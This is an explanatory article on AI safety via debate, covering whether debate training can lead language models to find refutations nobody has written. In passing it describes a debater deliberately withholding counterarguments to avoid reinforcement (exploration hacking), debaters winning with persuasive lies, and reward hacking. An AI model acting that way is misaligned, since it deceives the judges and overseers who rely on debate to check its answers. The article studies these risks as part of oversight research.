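# Refutations No Human Has Written in Superhuman AI Debate

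## How debate training is meant to expose a false answer

AI safety via debate is a proposed method of training AI systems to answer honestly when people cannot check the answers unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's choice of winner determines each debater's reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Their motivation was that people giving ordinary feedback can reward a good answer only if they recognise it as good, and a flaw may be too subtle for them to see. A second AI system of the same strength might see the flaw and point it out.

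The method therefore depends on refutations, meaning arguments that expose a real flaw in a false claim. Today's debaters are language models, which learn to argue from human-written text, but for some false claims no one has written a refutation. It is an open question whether debate training would lead a model to produce one anyway when the judge's decision is the only reward.

### The game and its central claim

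Both debaters see the same question, and each states an answer. The two answers may be identical, since nobody assigns either side a false answer to defend. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The payoff is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning. After training, the system can skip the debate and give only its opening answer, on the theory that it has learned to open with an answer it could defend.

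Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. A debater who changes her answer ("Wait, no... Hawaii!") has conceded. The debate follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments, without listing the merits of every destination. It ends at a leaf claim, the last and smallest claim it reaches, which the judge decides directly.

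The hope that honesty wins this game rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does hold, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at any Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own. They also hope that ordinary training methods can get close to such an equilibrium. These hopes can fail separately. For example, the game may reward honesty under perfect play, but no practical training run may reach perfect play.

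*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) makes the part about the game precise by defining a debate as truth-promoting if every equilibrium of the game leads to a correct answer. Kovařík and Carey expect this to be straightforward for a system of equations or a game of Go, where anyone can establish who won. They warn that when the question is which restaurant or immigration policy to choose, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. Their definition assumes optimal debaters, so it doesn't address the problem of training them.

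### What "for all y" promises

The reason for thinking that a weak judge could settle hard questions comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H. It takes the question q, a statement x by Alice and a reply y by Bob, and returns 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. In a debate with one statement each, Alice can force a win when

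*there is an x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) = 1.*

The formula means that Alice can make a statement x that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. If the formula is false, every x has at least one reply y that makes the judge rule against her. In a well-designed debate, that y is the refutation. Longer debates extend the pattern, so that Alice has a statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on.

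Each added layer lets the same judge settle harder problems. Alone, H can handle only problems in the class P, which a computer can solve quickly. With one AI system proposing solutions for H to check, H can also handle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, which contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. Irving and colleagues write this result as DEBATE = PSPACE but stress that it is an analogy, since they do not expect real machine learning systems to solve all such problems.

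Later theory has made the judge's share of the work look even smaller. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. In one of their constructions, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of about a million elementary logical steps, the judge reads 20 bits to see where Bob is pointing and three to check that step, or 23 in total. The judge can read so little only because Bob knows which step is wrong, and the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power to guarantee that he does.

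"For all y" ranges over every reply Bob could make, including sentences nobody has ever thought of. Training cannot cover them all, so the judge rules only on the replies Bob produces. If Alice's false statement survives those, she gets the reward, even though a reply Bob never produced would have refuted it. Training therefore tests only "for all y that Bob tried", a much weaker condition that a false answer can satisfy.

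Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) meet the same difficulty in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which tries to set out a full argument that a debate-trained system is safe. They describe an ideal computation that generates every argument and counterargument at every stage and has a simulated human judge rule on every path. Running it would take far too much computation. A single debate takes much less, but it is a good substitute only if the debaters pick the right path. So they ask for "exploration guarantees", evidence that the debaters are not missing large rewards from arguments they never try. They do not know how to get these guarantees and call the lack "a major gap". Their chief worry is that a model will deliberately hold back good counterarguments so that training does not reinforce them. But a debater can also miss a refutation unintentionally, because it never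 comes up. They list a possibility closer to that case, that training settles into a mediocre strategy and stays there, and they have no good evidence against it.

### Miscounting the primes up to 16

Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers to show how a debate narrows down a lie. In a small version of the problem, Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many of her seven are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Bob picks the half in which he says the count is wrong, Alice divides that half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

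| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice divides it | True division | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge now has to decide whether 15 is prime. It is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. The judge's only other task was to check that each pair of counts added up to the count they were split from. Alice could not have won by placing the lie elsewhere, because her total was wrong and any two counts that add up to it must include at least one wrong count. If she had claimed five primes in the lower half and two in the upper, Bob would have challenged the lower half. If she had said six and divided it truthfully, every challenge would have ended at a number she described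 correctly. Sixteen numbers take four halvings and a million take about twenty, so the judge's work grows very little as the range gets larger.

Bob's work does grow, because at every step he has to know which half contains the error, and in general that means knowing the true counts. The best known method of counting the primes below 2<sup>n</sup> takes on the order of 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps, which is far too many once n is large. If Bob tossed a coin at each step instead, one wrong choice would lose him the debate, because Alice has confined her lie to the number 15 and everything she says about the other half is true. He would reach 15 in one debate out of sixteen. For the primes up to a million, with the lie still confined to one number, his chance would be about one in a million. Every one of these debates contains a refutation that the judge would accept at once, but Bob would rarely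 find it by guessing.

Barnes and Christiano drew a similar lesson in *Debate update* after testing debate with human debaters and judges. The PSPACE result had assumed debaters with unlimited computation, and Barnes and Christiano came to regard their earlier hope for limited debaters as "overly optimistic". They concluded that with limited debaters, one can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has enough computation to verify.

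The one machine experiment in the 2018 paper largely avoided the problem of finding replies. It used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The debaters could see the whole image. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the debaters revealed in turn after each had committed to a digit. The judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels, and the honest debater won 88.9% of the debates. The debaters were untrained and chose their moves with a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations per move and initially gave every available pixel the same weight. This is decent evidence that honesty has an advantage when the possible replies are few enough to search and none starts out neglected, but it may not apply to a debater that has to find one sentence among all possible sentences.

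### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and self-play

A language model gets its first abilities from pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such models learn from examples in very large datasets, without hand-written instructions, and when a model makes an error, an algorithm adjusts its weights (the strengths of the connections inside it) so that it does better. For a language model, the examples are text, most of it written by people, and the task is to predict what comes next. The result is a base model, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and therefore to every argument it might make in a debate. Those probabilities are its human-text prior. A base model can write things that appear nowhere in its data. In the report's example, a model trained on enough 19th-century romantic English poetry can produce new poems, but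 in the same style.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Each output the model produces receives a score, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make highly scored outputs more probable. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, applied this to debates about mathematics problems, in which Alice offered a solution and Bob criticised it. A weaker model, whose weights stayed fixed, acted as judge. For each debate they sampled the judge's decision eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25, before any penalties for length or format. This is a verdict reward, one that consists only of the judge's decision. They used the known answers to the problems to measure the results, but not to train the debaters. Bob learned from the scores of his own critiques, without being shown a correct one.

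In self-play, the opponent is a copy or an earlier version of the model in training. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) traces the method to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s. Kenton and colleagues had a single model play both Alice and Bob under different instructions, and both roles updated the same weights. If Alice were much stronger than Bob, she could tell lies that he could not refute. Sharing weights keeps the two roughly equal in strength, but it probably also gives them similar blind spots. Irving and colleagues worried that if both debaters became honest, they would have no lies to expose and would forget how to expose them, so one of them could go back to lying and win for a while. They knew of no theory that explains why self-play should settle stably on optimal play.

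### Random beginnings and human text

In the 2018 proposal, Alice and Bob learn by self-play, starting as randomly initialised agents. At first Alice only has to beat a random opponent. As she improves, Bob's task gets harder and he has to improve too, so the difficulty rises by itself. Confidence in this approach came largely from Go. Irving and colleagues treat AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as a debate system in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes how AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi from scratch by self-play. The 2018 proposal includes human-written statements only as a variant, which would bring debate closer to amplification, a related training method. OpenAI said in its announcement of the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), that language models were too weak to take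 part and that the success of self-play in Go gave no theoretical guarantee for debate.

Current work starts from pretrained models. Buhl and colleagues imagine using debate to train a model that has been pretrained to predict text. Kenton and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that had been pretrained and then given a round of supervised training. Even *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) requires a pretrained model as an input to its algorithm. According to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), most self-play with language models is limited to code and mathematics because automatic checkers can supply the reward there.

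Debate training starts with pretrained models because two random text generators would produce gibberish, and a judge would have no grounds for preferring either side. Random Go programs can learn from their very first game, since they still make legal moves and the rules determine a winner. By its first debate, a pretrained debater also has strong expectations, learned from people, about which arguments are worth making.

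## What it means for a refutation to be absent from human text

Bob may fail to refute a false answer because the refutation he needed is unwritten, meaning it is correct but appears nowhere in human-written text. He may also fail for four other reasons, and the win-loss record can look the same in every case.

Bob may know the flaw and not mention it, perhaps because people seldom point out such flaws in the texts he learned from. A different prompt might then be enough to get him to mention it. Finding the flaw may take more computation than anyone can do, as in the prime-counting debate with large numbers, or in an obfuscated argument, where the error is hidden among more steps than either debater can check. Bob may withhold the refutation on purpose, as Buhl and colleagues fear; researchers call this exploration hacking. Or he may state a correct refutation that the judge does not credit.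 The judge is then at fault, but the lost reward will still teach Bob to stop making the argument.

An unwritten refutation may take little compute to produce and be easy for the judge to follow. Bob misses it because nothing he learned from people leads him to it.

### New words and old ideas

If "absent" means that no one has written the exact words, nearly every refutation is absent from human text. Suppose a writer has ten reasonable choices for each word of a twenty-word sentence. That allows 10<sup>20</sup> sentences, and eight billion people each writing one a day would need about 34 million years to write them all. A debater's twenty-word reply is therefore probably a new sentence, even if its point is common.

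A refutation is absent from a body of text fixed at some date, such as everything people had written by the time a company trained its model, if no passage in it contains the same argument, in any wording, notation or language, or a proof of something from which the refutation obviously follows. People can still disagree about what counts as the same argument and what is obvious. Absent refutations also differ greatly in how far they are from anything people have written, so it helps to separate three grades: a new instance of a written pattern, a new combination of written steps, and an argument that needs a concept or method no text contains.

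### A new instance of a written pattern

The simplest case is a new counterexample found by a known method. Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician famous for posing problems, offered $1,000 for a proof or disproof of his conjecture that every finite Sidon set can be extended to a perfect difference set. A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no difference between two members occurs twice. A perfect difference set is a set whose differences, counted around a clock with some number of hours v, give every number from 1 to v − 1 exactly once. For example, {1, 2, 4} is a perfect difference set on a clock with seven hours.

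Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, showed that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} cannot be extended to a perfect difference set. They generated many perfect difference sets by computer and noticed which Sidon sets never appeared inside them. Their proof uses two facts from geometry. If a perfect difference set has an even number of members, at most two of them can have their doubles in the set. This rules out an even number, because the doubles of 1, 2 and 4 are all in the set. If the number of members is odd and two of them have their doubles in the set, then all of them must. The set would therefore have to contain 16, the double of 8, but this is impossible because 16 − 13 equals 4 − 1 and no difference may occur twice.

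While preparing the paper, Alexeev and Mixon discovered that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample, {−8, −6, 0, 1, 4}, in 1947, about three decades before Erdős first posed the problem. The geometric proof is also Hall's, so although Alexeev and Mixon's five numbers were new, the method of refuting the conjecture was already in print.

### A new combination of written steps

Erdős Problem 728 is about how far a + b can exceed n when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, with a and b both kept well below n. Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Suppose a debater claims that the excess is always small compared with log n. A proof from January 2026 refutes this: for any chosen multiple of log n, the excess is at least that large in infinitely many cases. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains the proof, which was produced by two AI systems,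 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle.

The proof first sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that k is the excess. The problem then becomes whether one binomial coefficient, "m + k choose k", divides another, "2m choose m". This can be checked one prime p at a time. Kummer proved in the 19th century that the number of times p divides "2m choose m" equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For m = 3 and p = 2, the sum is 11 + 11 = 110 in binary, with two carries, and "6 choose 3" is 20, which 2 divides twice. The last step is a counting argument. Among the numbers between M and 2M, for large M, very few produce too few carries for some small prime, and very few are just below a number divisible by an unusually high power of a prime. Some m therefore avoids both problems for every prime.

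All these tools were in the literature. Carl Pomerance had used the same approach to similar divisibility questions, mostly with k fixed, while the new proof lets k grow with log n. When participants in an online forum asked Pomerance about it, he replied that he could get a similar result by modifying his own argument and adding a lemma. That lemma was identical to one in the AI systems' proof. So the combination was new, as far as anyone knows, but a specialist could reach it once asked.

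Other combinations connect ideas from fields that are further apart. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes how a model turned a question about Max-Cut, a problem of dividing a network in two, into one about minimising energy over probability distributions on a sphere. Theorems from a distant part of mathematics then applied to the new question.

### An argument that needs a new concept

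Describing a refutation that needs an unwritten concept would put the concept into writing, so any example has to come from the past. Before the 1870s, a mathematician could have claimed that all the decimal numbers between 0 and 1 can be listed as first, second, third and so on, without leaving any out. Georg Cantor proved this false in 1874, and in 1891 he published the method behind the argument that textbooks now use.

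Take any such list. Write a new decimal whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first number, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second number, and so on. If the list begins 0.500…, 0.333…, 0.141…, the new number could begin 0.642. It differs from every number on the list in at least one place, so the list left it out. (Using only the digits 1 to 8 avoids the complication that 0.4999… equals 0.5.)

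A judge could check this in a few minutes. Finding it required the idea that infinite collections can differ in size, and a way to build one number from an entire infinite list. But even here some of the material was old. Galileo had paired the whole numbers with their squares in 1638, and Cantor used the same kind of pairing to compare infinite sizes.

The boundaries between the grades are therefore blurred. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of open problems, that solutions often combine existing ideas in a new way, and that a small change to a known method may solve even a famously difficult problem. Experts can take a long time to decide whether a proof contains a significant new idea.

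### How the grades compare with Boden's forms of creativity

The grades resemble the three forms of creativity that Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, called combinational, exploratory and transformational. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as the proof of Problem 728 does. Exploratory creativity works within a conceptual space, an established style of thought such as a theory or a branch of mathematics. Boden remarked that in such a space "many thoughts are possible, only some of which may actually have been thought" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026). New instances of a written pattern are exploratory. Transformational creativity, according to *Difficulties with Boden's distinction*, constructs a new conceptual space, and Cantor's argument comes closest to that.

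The match is imperfect because Boden was classifying mental processes. Oxford University Press, describing one of her books, says that each form is defined by the kind of psychological process that generates the idea. The grades used here compare the finished argument with existing text. If a computer reached {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} by testing millions of sets and a mathematician reached it by analogy, their refutations would have the same grade. Grading the finished argument is more useful for debate because a debater's internal process is hard to observe, but it requires someone to know what the existing text contains.

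### The Erdős problems that already had solutions

An episode in October 2025 showed how hard it is to know whether something is absent from human text. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects Erdős's problems and marks each one as open or solved. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as Futurism's *Do the Math* reported. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom explained that GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about, and that "open" on his website meant only that he hadn't seen a solution.

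The work behind the post was a literature search from the start. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that they had asked the model to look for published solutions to every problem listed as open, and that it found ten. The papers were hard to find for ordinary reasons. One solved Problem 515 as a special case of a theorem about a wider class of functions, without mentioning Erdős or his problem. The solution to Problem 1043 was in a brief comment between two theorems, and it relied mostly on an earlier paper in German.

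In another case, the literature lacked only one easy step. A partial result on Problem 750 needed a graph in which every group of m points contains nearly m/2 points with no links among them. GPT-5 found a paper with a graph in which every group of m points contains nearly m points that split into two sides, with no links inside either side. It then supplied the missing step, which was to take the larger side, since that side has at least half of those points. It is unclear whether such an argument counts as written, and a definition that depends on what is obvious cannot fully settle the question.

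Later researchers ran into the same difficulty even when they were looking out for it. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, on 700 problems that Bloom's website still marked as open in December 2025. Aletheia correctly answered the intended question in 13 cases. In five of these it had found an existing solution in the literature, and in three more it had produced its own solution but people then found an earlier one. The other five seemed new, down from nine before the team finished checking the literature, which took longer than any other part of the project. One of Aletheia's answers, a simple counterexample to Problem 397, turned out to solve a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

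Counts across many projects suggest that such discoveries are common. By the lower of two counts in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), AI systems working largely on their own produced 81 results on Erdős problems for which nobody knew of comparable literature beforehand. People later found such literature for 24, or about 30 percent. The true share could be higher, because failing to find an earlier paper does not prove that none exists. Sothanaphan makes this point about Problem 728, where a forum participant with a good record of finding earlier solutions had found none. Feng and colleagues call their own classification "an upper bound on novelty" for the same reason.

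When a model trained through debate produces a refutation that nobody present recognizes, that is weak evidence that self-play invented it. Human text contains many arguments that no living person remembers or has connected to the question being debated, and the model may have been trained on them.

### Better tests for absence

A failed search is still some evidence of absence if the searcher is good. After the October episode, Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others began posting reports of problems for which language models could find no published solution. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate" that the solution is unlikely to be in the literature.

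A stronger test uses an argument first published after the end of a model's training data, since the model cannot have learned it from that publication. Bubeck tried this with a theorem about gradient descent, a standard optimisation method. The first version of the paper proved a result for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how quickly the slope can change, and a revised version extended this to 1.75/L. The work was too recent for GPT-5's training data. Given the first version, GPT-5 Pro reached 1.5/L by a proof quite different from the one in the revision. That difference makes it less likely that the model copied the revision, as does Bubeck's check that it had not searched the web. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) gives dates for many research problems and offers them as a benchmark for rediscovery, so testers could run similar checks on a larger scale.

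Arguments that their authors have kept private are safer still. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project whose contributors supplied ten problems from their own research, with short proofs they had never published or posted online. In its second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade on seven of the ten. Because the proofs were unpublished, the complete versions were very likely absent from the training data. But the systems may still have read every step separately, so a passing grade doesn't show whether a system combined known steps in a new way or introduced a new concept.

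Reading a model's reasoning is less reliable. Feng and colleagues checked Aletheia's logs for signs of copying and found none in the three cases of rediscovery, but they could not rule out that the model had absorbed the solutions during pretraining, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". Bubeck and colleagues include an example from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who thought GPT-5 had proved half of a result they had wondered about for years. The proof was exactly the one Noga Alon had put online nearly three years earlier, and GPT-5 had not mentioned him.

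### The probability that a base model produces the argument

Even a perfect record of human text would not settle what matters most for training, which is whether Bob will ever make the argument. A more practical measure is the probability that the base model produces it in a given debate:

*p = the sum of P(w | x) over every reply w that states the refutation,*

where x is the debate so far and P(w | x) is the probability the base model gives to the reply w. Adding up all the wordings removes the problem with literal absence, because a common idea can have a high total even if each exact sentence is extremely unlikely.

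Nobody can list every wording of a refutation, but a tester can estimate the probability p that a reply contains it by sampling many replies and counting how many do. A thousand samples have about a 63 percent chance of including the refutation at least once if p is one in a thousand, but only about a 0.1 percent chance if p is one in a million. If the refutation never appears in 10,000 samples, the tester can be 95 percent confident that p is below about three in 10,000, but cannot conclude that it is zero.

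This probability doesn't reliably indicate whether an argument has been written down. Hall's counterexample had been in print since 1947, yet Alexeev and Mixon report that no language model could find it, even after they told the models that it existed. Hall had mentioned it in a single sentence after a theorem, and they suspect that a paywall kept most of the paper out of the training data. A model can also easily find a refutation that no one has written. If someone writes a new program today and wrongly claims that it never returns a negative number, no text gives the input that refutes the claim, but a model may well try that input first.

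The probability also depends on what comes before the reply. Bubeck and colleagues report that Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole. The model wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. In a new conversation, he first asked about the simpler case of empty, flat space, then repeated the original question, and the model answered correctly. GPT-5 Pro is not a base model, so this is indirect evidence, but a base model's output also depends on its prompt. In a debate the transcript is part of the prompt, so one of Alice's statements could make a refutation much more or less likely. The probability also depends on how long the model can reason. Bubeck reports that OpenAI's internal models, which could think for hours, derived the full 1.75/L bound without seeing the first version of the paper.

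The most serious limitation is that a tester has to recognise the refutation to count it. The measure therefore works for arguments someone already has, such as recent or unpublished proofs. If no one knows how to refute a false claim, the tester doesn't know what to look for in the samples, and a p of one in a hundred could go unnoticed as easily as a p of one in a billion.

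## How pretraining decides which refutations are tried

Debate training can reinforce an argument only after a debater has made it, and at the start of training, the prior learned from human text determines how often that happens. An argument may be improbable under that prior because it is bad or because nobody has thought of it, and the probability alone doesn't indicate which.

### How rare a whole argument can be

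An argument usually takes several steps, and a debater has to produce all of them. The probability of the whole argument is

*p = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>,*

where each factor is the probability of one step, given that the debater has already taken the steps before it. If different sequences of steps lead to the same refutation, their probabilities add up. Suppose a refutation has five steps and Bob takes each with probability 0.1. Then p is 0.00001, or one in 100,000. The chance of seeing the refutation at least once in N independent samples is

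*1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>,*

which for 64 samples is about 0.06 percent.

One very strange step can lower p more than several moderately unlikely ones. Imagine a model pretrained only on text from before 1870 that has to refute the claim that a list can contain every decimal between 0 and 1. Parts of Cantor's refutation would be ordinary, such as supposing that the list exists and looking for a number it leaves out. Building that number digit by digit from the list would be far from anything in the text. If that step has a probability of 0.000001 and the other four still have 0.1 each, p falls to 10<sup>−10</sup>. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly sampling stops helping.

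| Probabilities of the five steps | p | Chance in 64 samples | Chance in 10,000 samples | Chance in 1 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 each | 0.03 | 87% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 each | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 0.06% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 for four, 0.000001 for one | 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.0000006% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

A long argument can be rare even if every step is likely. An argument with 100 steps, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Buhl and colleagues raise the related worry that a model in a debate may hold much of its knowledge as rules of thumb, and that turning these into step-by-step arguments could require very large trees of claims.

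Sampling settings also affect how often a model takes rare steps. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely ones. At temperature 1, it uses its original probabilities unchanged. At 0.6, a common choice in tests, a token a million times less likely than the leading one becomes ten billion times less likely. Many testers also exclude the least likely tokens, such as those making up the last 5 percent of the probability, so a refutation that needs one of them cannot appear. At temperature 2, the same token would be only a thousand times less likely than the leading one, but every other unlikely token would become more likely too, and a long argument would soon turn into nonsense.

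### When every sample fails

A widely used training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has a model answer the same question several times and compares the results. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why it gets nothing from a question that is too hard. Answer i receives the advantage

*A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − r̄) / (σ + ε),*

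where r<sub>i</sub> is its reward, r̄ is the average reward in the group, σ is the standard deviation of those rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. If one of eight critiques earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful one has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight earn 0, every advantage is 0, and the rewards do not change the weights at all. With p at 0.00001, this happens in all but about one in 12,500 groups of eight.

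A single success would have a strong effect. In a group of 64, its advantage would be about 7.9, because the formula gives rarer successes more weight. But getting one is hard, and punishing every failure would not solve this, since making the failed replies less probable does not single out the refutation from the other replies Bob has not tried.

A debater's attempts within a group will seldom earn exactly the same reward, because the judge's verdict can be a matter of degree. In the training run by Kenton and colleagues, for example, the reward was the share of eight judge votes that a debater won. If Bob's critiques all miss the flaw, some will still get more votes than others, and training will reinforce the most persuasive of them. His reward can then rise steadily while his probability of producing the real refutation stays where pretraining left it or falls.

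### The price of moving away from the base model

Many developers also subtract a penalty from the reward when a model moves away from its base model. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's replies, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each reply is than under the base model. Training then maximises the average reward minus α times the KL divergence, where the weight α sets the strength of the penalty.

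Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, blame this penalty for keeping trained models within the range of their base models. They prove that the best possible model under the penalty gives each reply y a probability proportional to

*e<sup>r(y)/α</sup> × P<sub>base</sub>(y).*

Training can't raise the probability of a reply if it starts at exactly zero, but a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero. The important question is therefore how much training it takes to raise a very small probability.

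Take the refutation with p = 10<sup>−10</sup> and suppose training raises it to one half, while all the other replies shrink in proportion. The KL divergence is

*½ ln(0.5 / 10<sup>−10</sup>) + ½ ln(0.5 / 1) ≈ 11.17 − 0.35 = 10.82*

nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With α at 0.01, the penalty is about 0.11. If the refutation earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the average reward rises by 0.5, so the change is well worth its price. Making the refutation almost certain would cost about 23 nats, or 0.23, for a gain of nearly 1. The logarithm keeps the price low: an argument a thousand times rarer would cost only about 3.5 nats more to bring up to one half.

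The penalty can still matter if it is large or if the refutation's reward is only slightly higher than that of other replies. With α at 0.1, the formula multiplies the refutation's odds by about 22,000, which raises them only to two in a million. The result is the same with α at 0.01 if the refutation's reward is just 0.1 higher than that of a familiar but mistaken critique. That could easily happen with a judge who gives some credit to nearly anything plausible.

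When a refutation is decisive and the penalty is modest, though, the main obstacle is getting the model to produce the refutation during training. The formula describes the best model, but a training run can move towards it only by sampling replies and comparing their rewards. Deng and colleagues propose reversing the KL divergence, so that the penalty falls mainly on dropping replies the base model used to give and only lightly on adding new ones. But their method still samples from the model in training, so Bob would have to produce the refutation before any reward could reinforce it.

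### The dispute over going beyond the base model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the current argument about whether reinforcement learning adds anything that a base model could not already produce. The paper compared models before and after training on problems with automatically checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

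The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' results. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school-level problems that a base model rarely solved, and found that the model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

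Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model's existing solutions more frequent and loses some of the rare ones. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 samples helped slightly, but the base model still did better at large k. A KL penalty cannot be the cause, because these runs did not use one. When they added one with a weight of 0.001, pass@1 hardly changed but pass@128 was much lower, so even a small penalty may reduce variety. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, extended what the small model could solve. That supports the explanation based on sampling, since worked solutions contain steps that the small model would almost never have tried.

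Deng and colleagues got a more hopeful result with their reversed penalty. They looked at problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. After training with the reversed penalty, the model solved 35 percent of these problems from the 2024 competition and 48 percent from 2025. But the model trained with the ordinary penalty also solved 25 and 17 percent, so that penalty had not confined it to problems the base model could solve in 1,024 attempts. Results on the full 2024 competition differed little, at 78 percent for the base model, 74 percent with the ordinary penalty and 81 percent with the reversed one.

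*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on the sceptical side. It compares 20 published models with the models they started from. The starting models could already reason at length, so they are not strictly base models. Each model tried every problem eight times. Yang defines "reach" as the trained model's score on problems its starting model got wrong all eight times, minus the starting model's score on problems the trained model got wrong all eight times. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or from being right more often on problems the starting model could already solve.

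Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only about five (3.5 percent) held up when resampled or read. One of the 20 models came from ProRL, a project whose developers had reported that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. When that model was tested on physics problems under the limit used in its training, its entire gain came from finishing within that limit.

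Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each. These problems are easy, so this result is only weak evidence about hard ones. In another small model, 2,000 further training steps raised the share of correct answers, regardless of format, from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, so longer training seems to add some reasoning ability.

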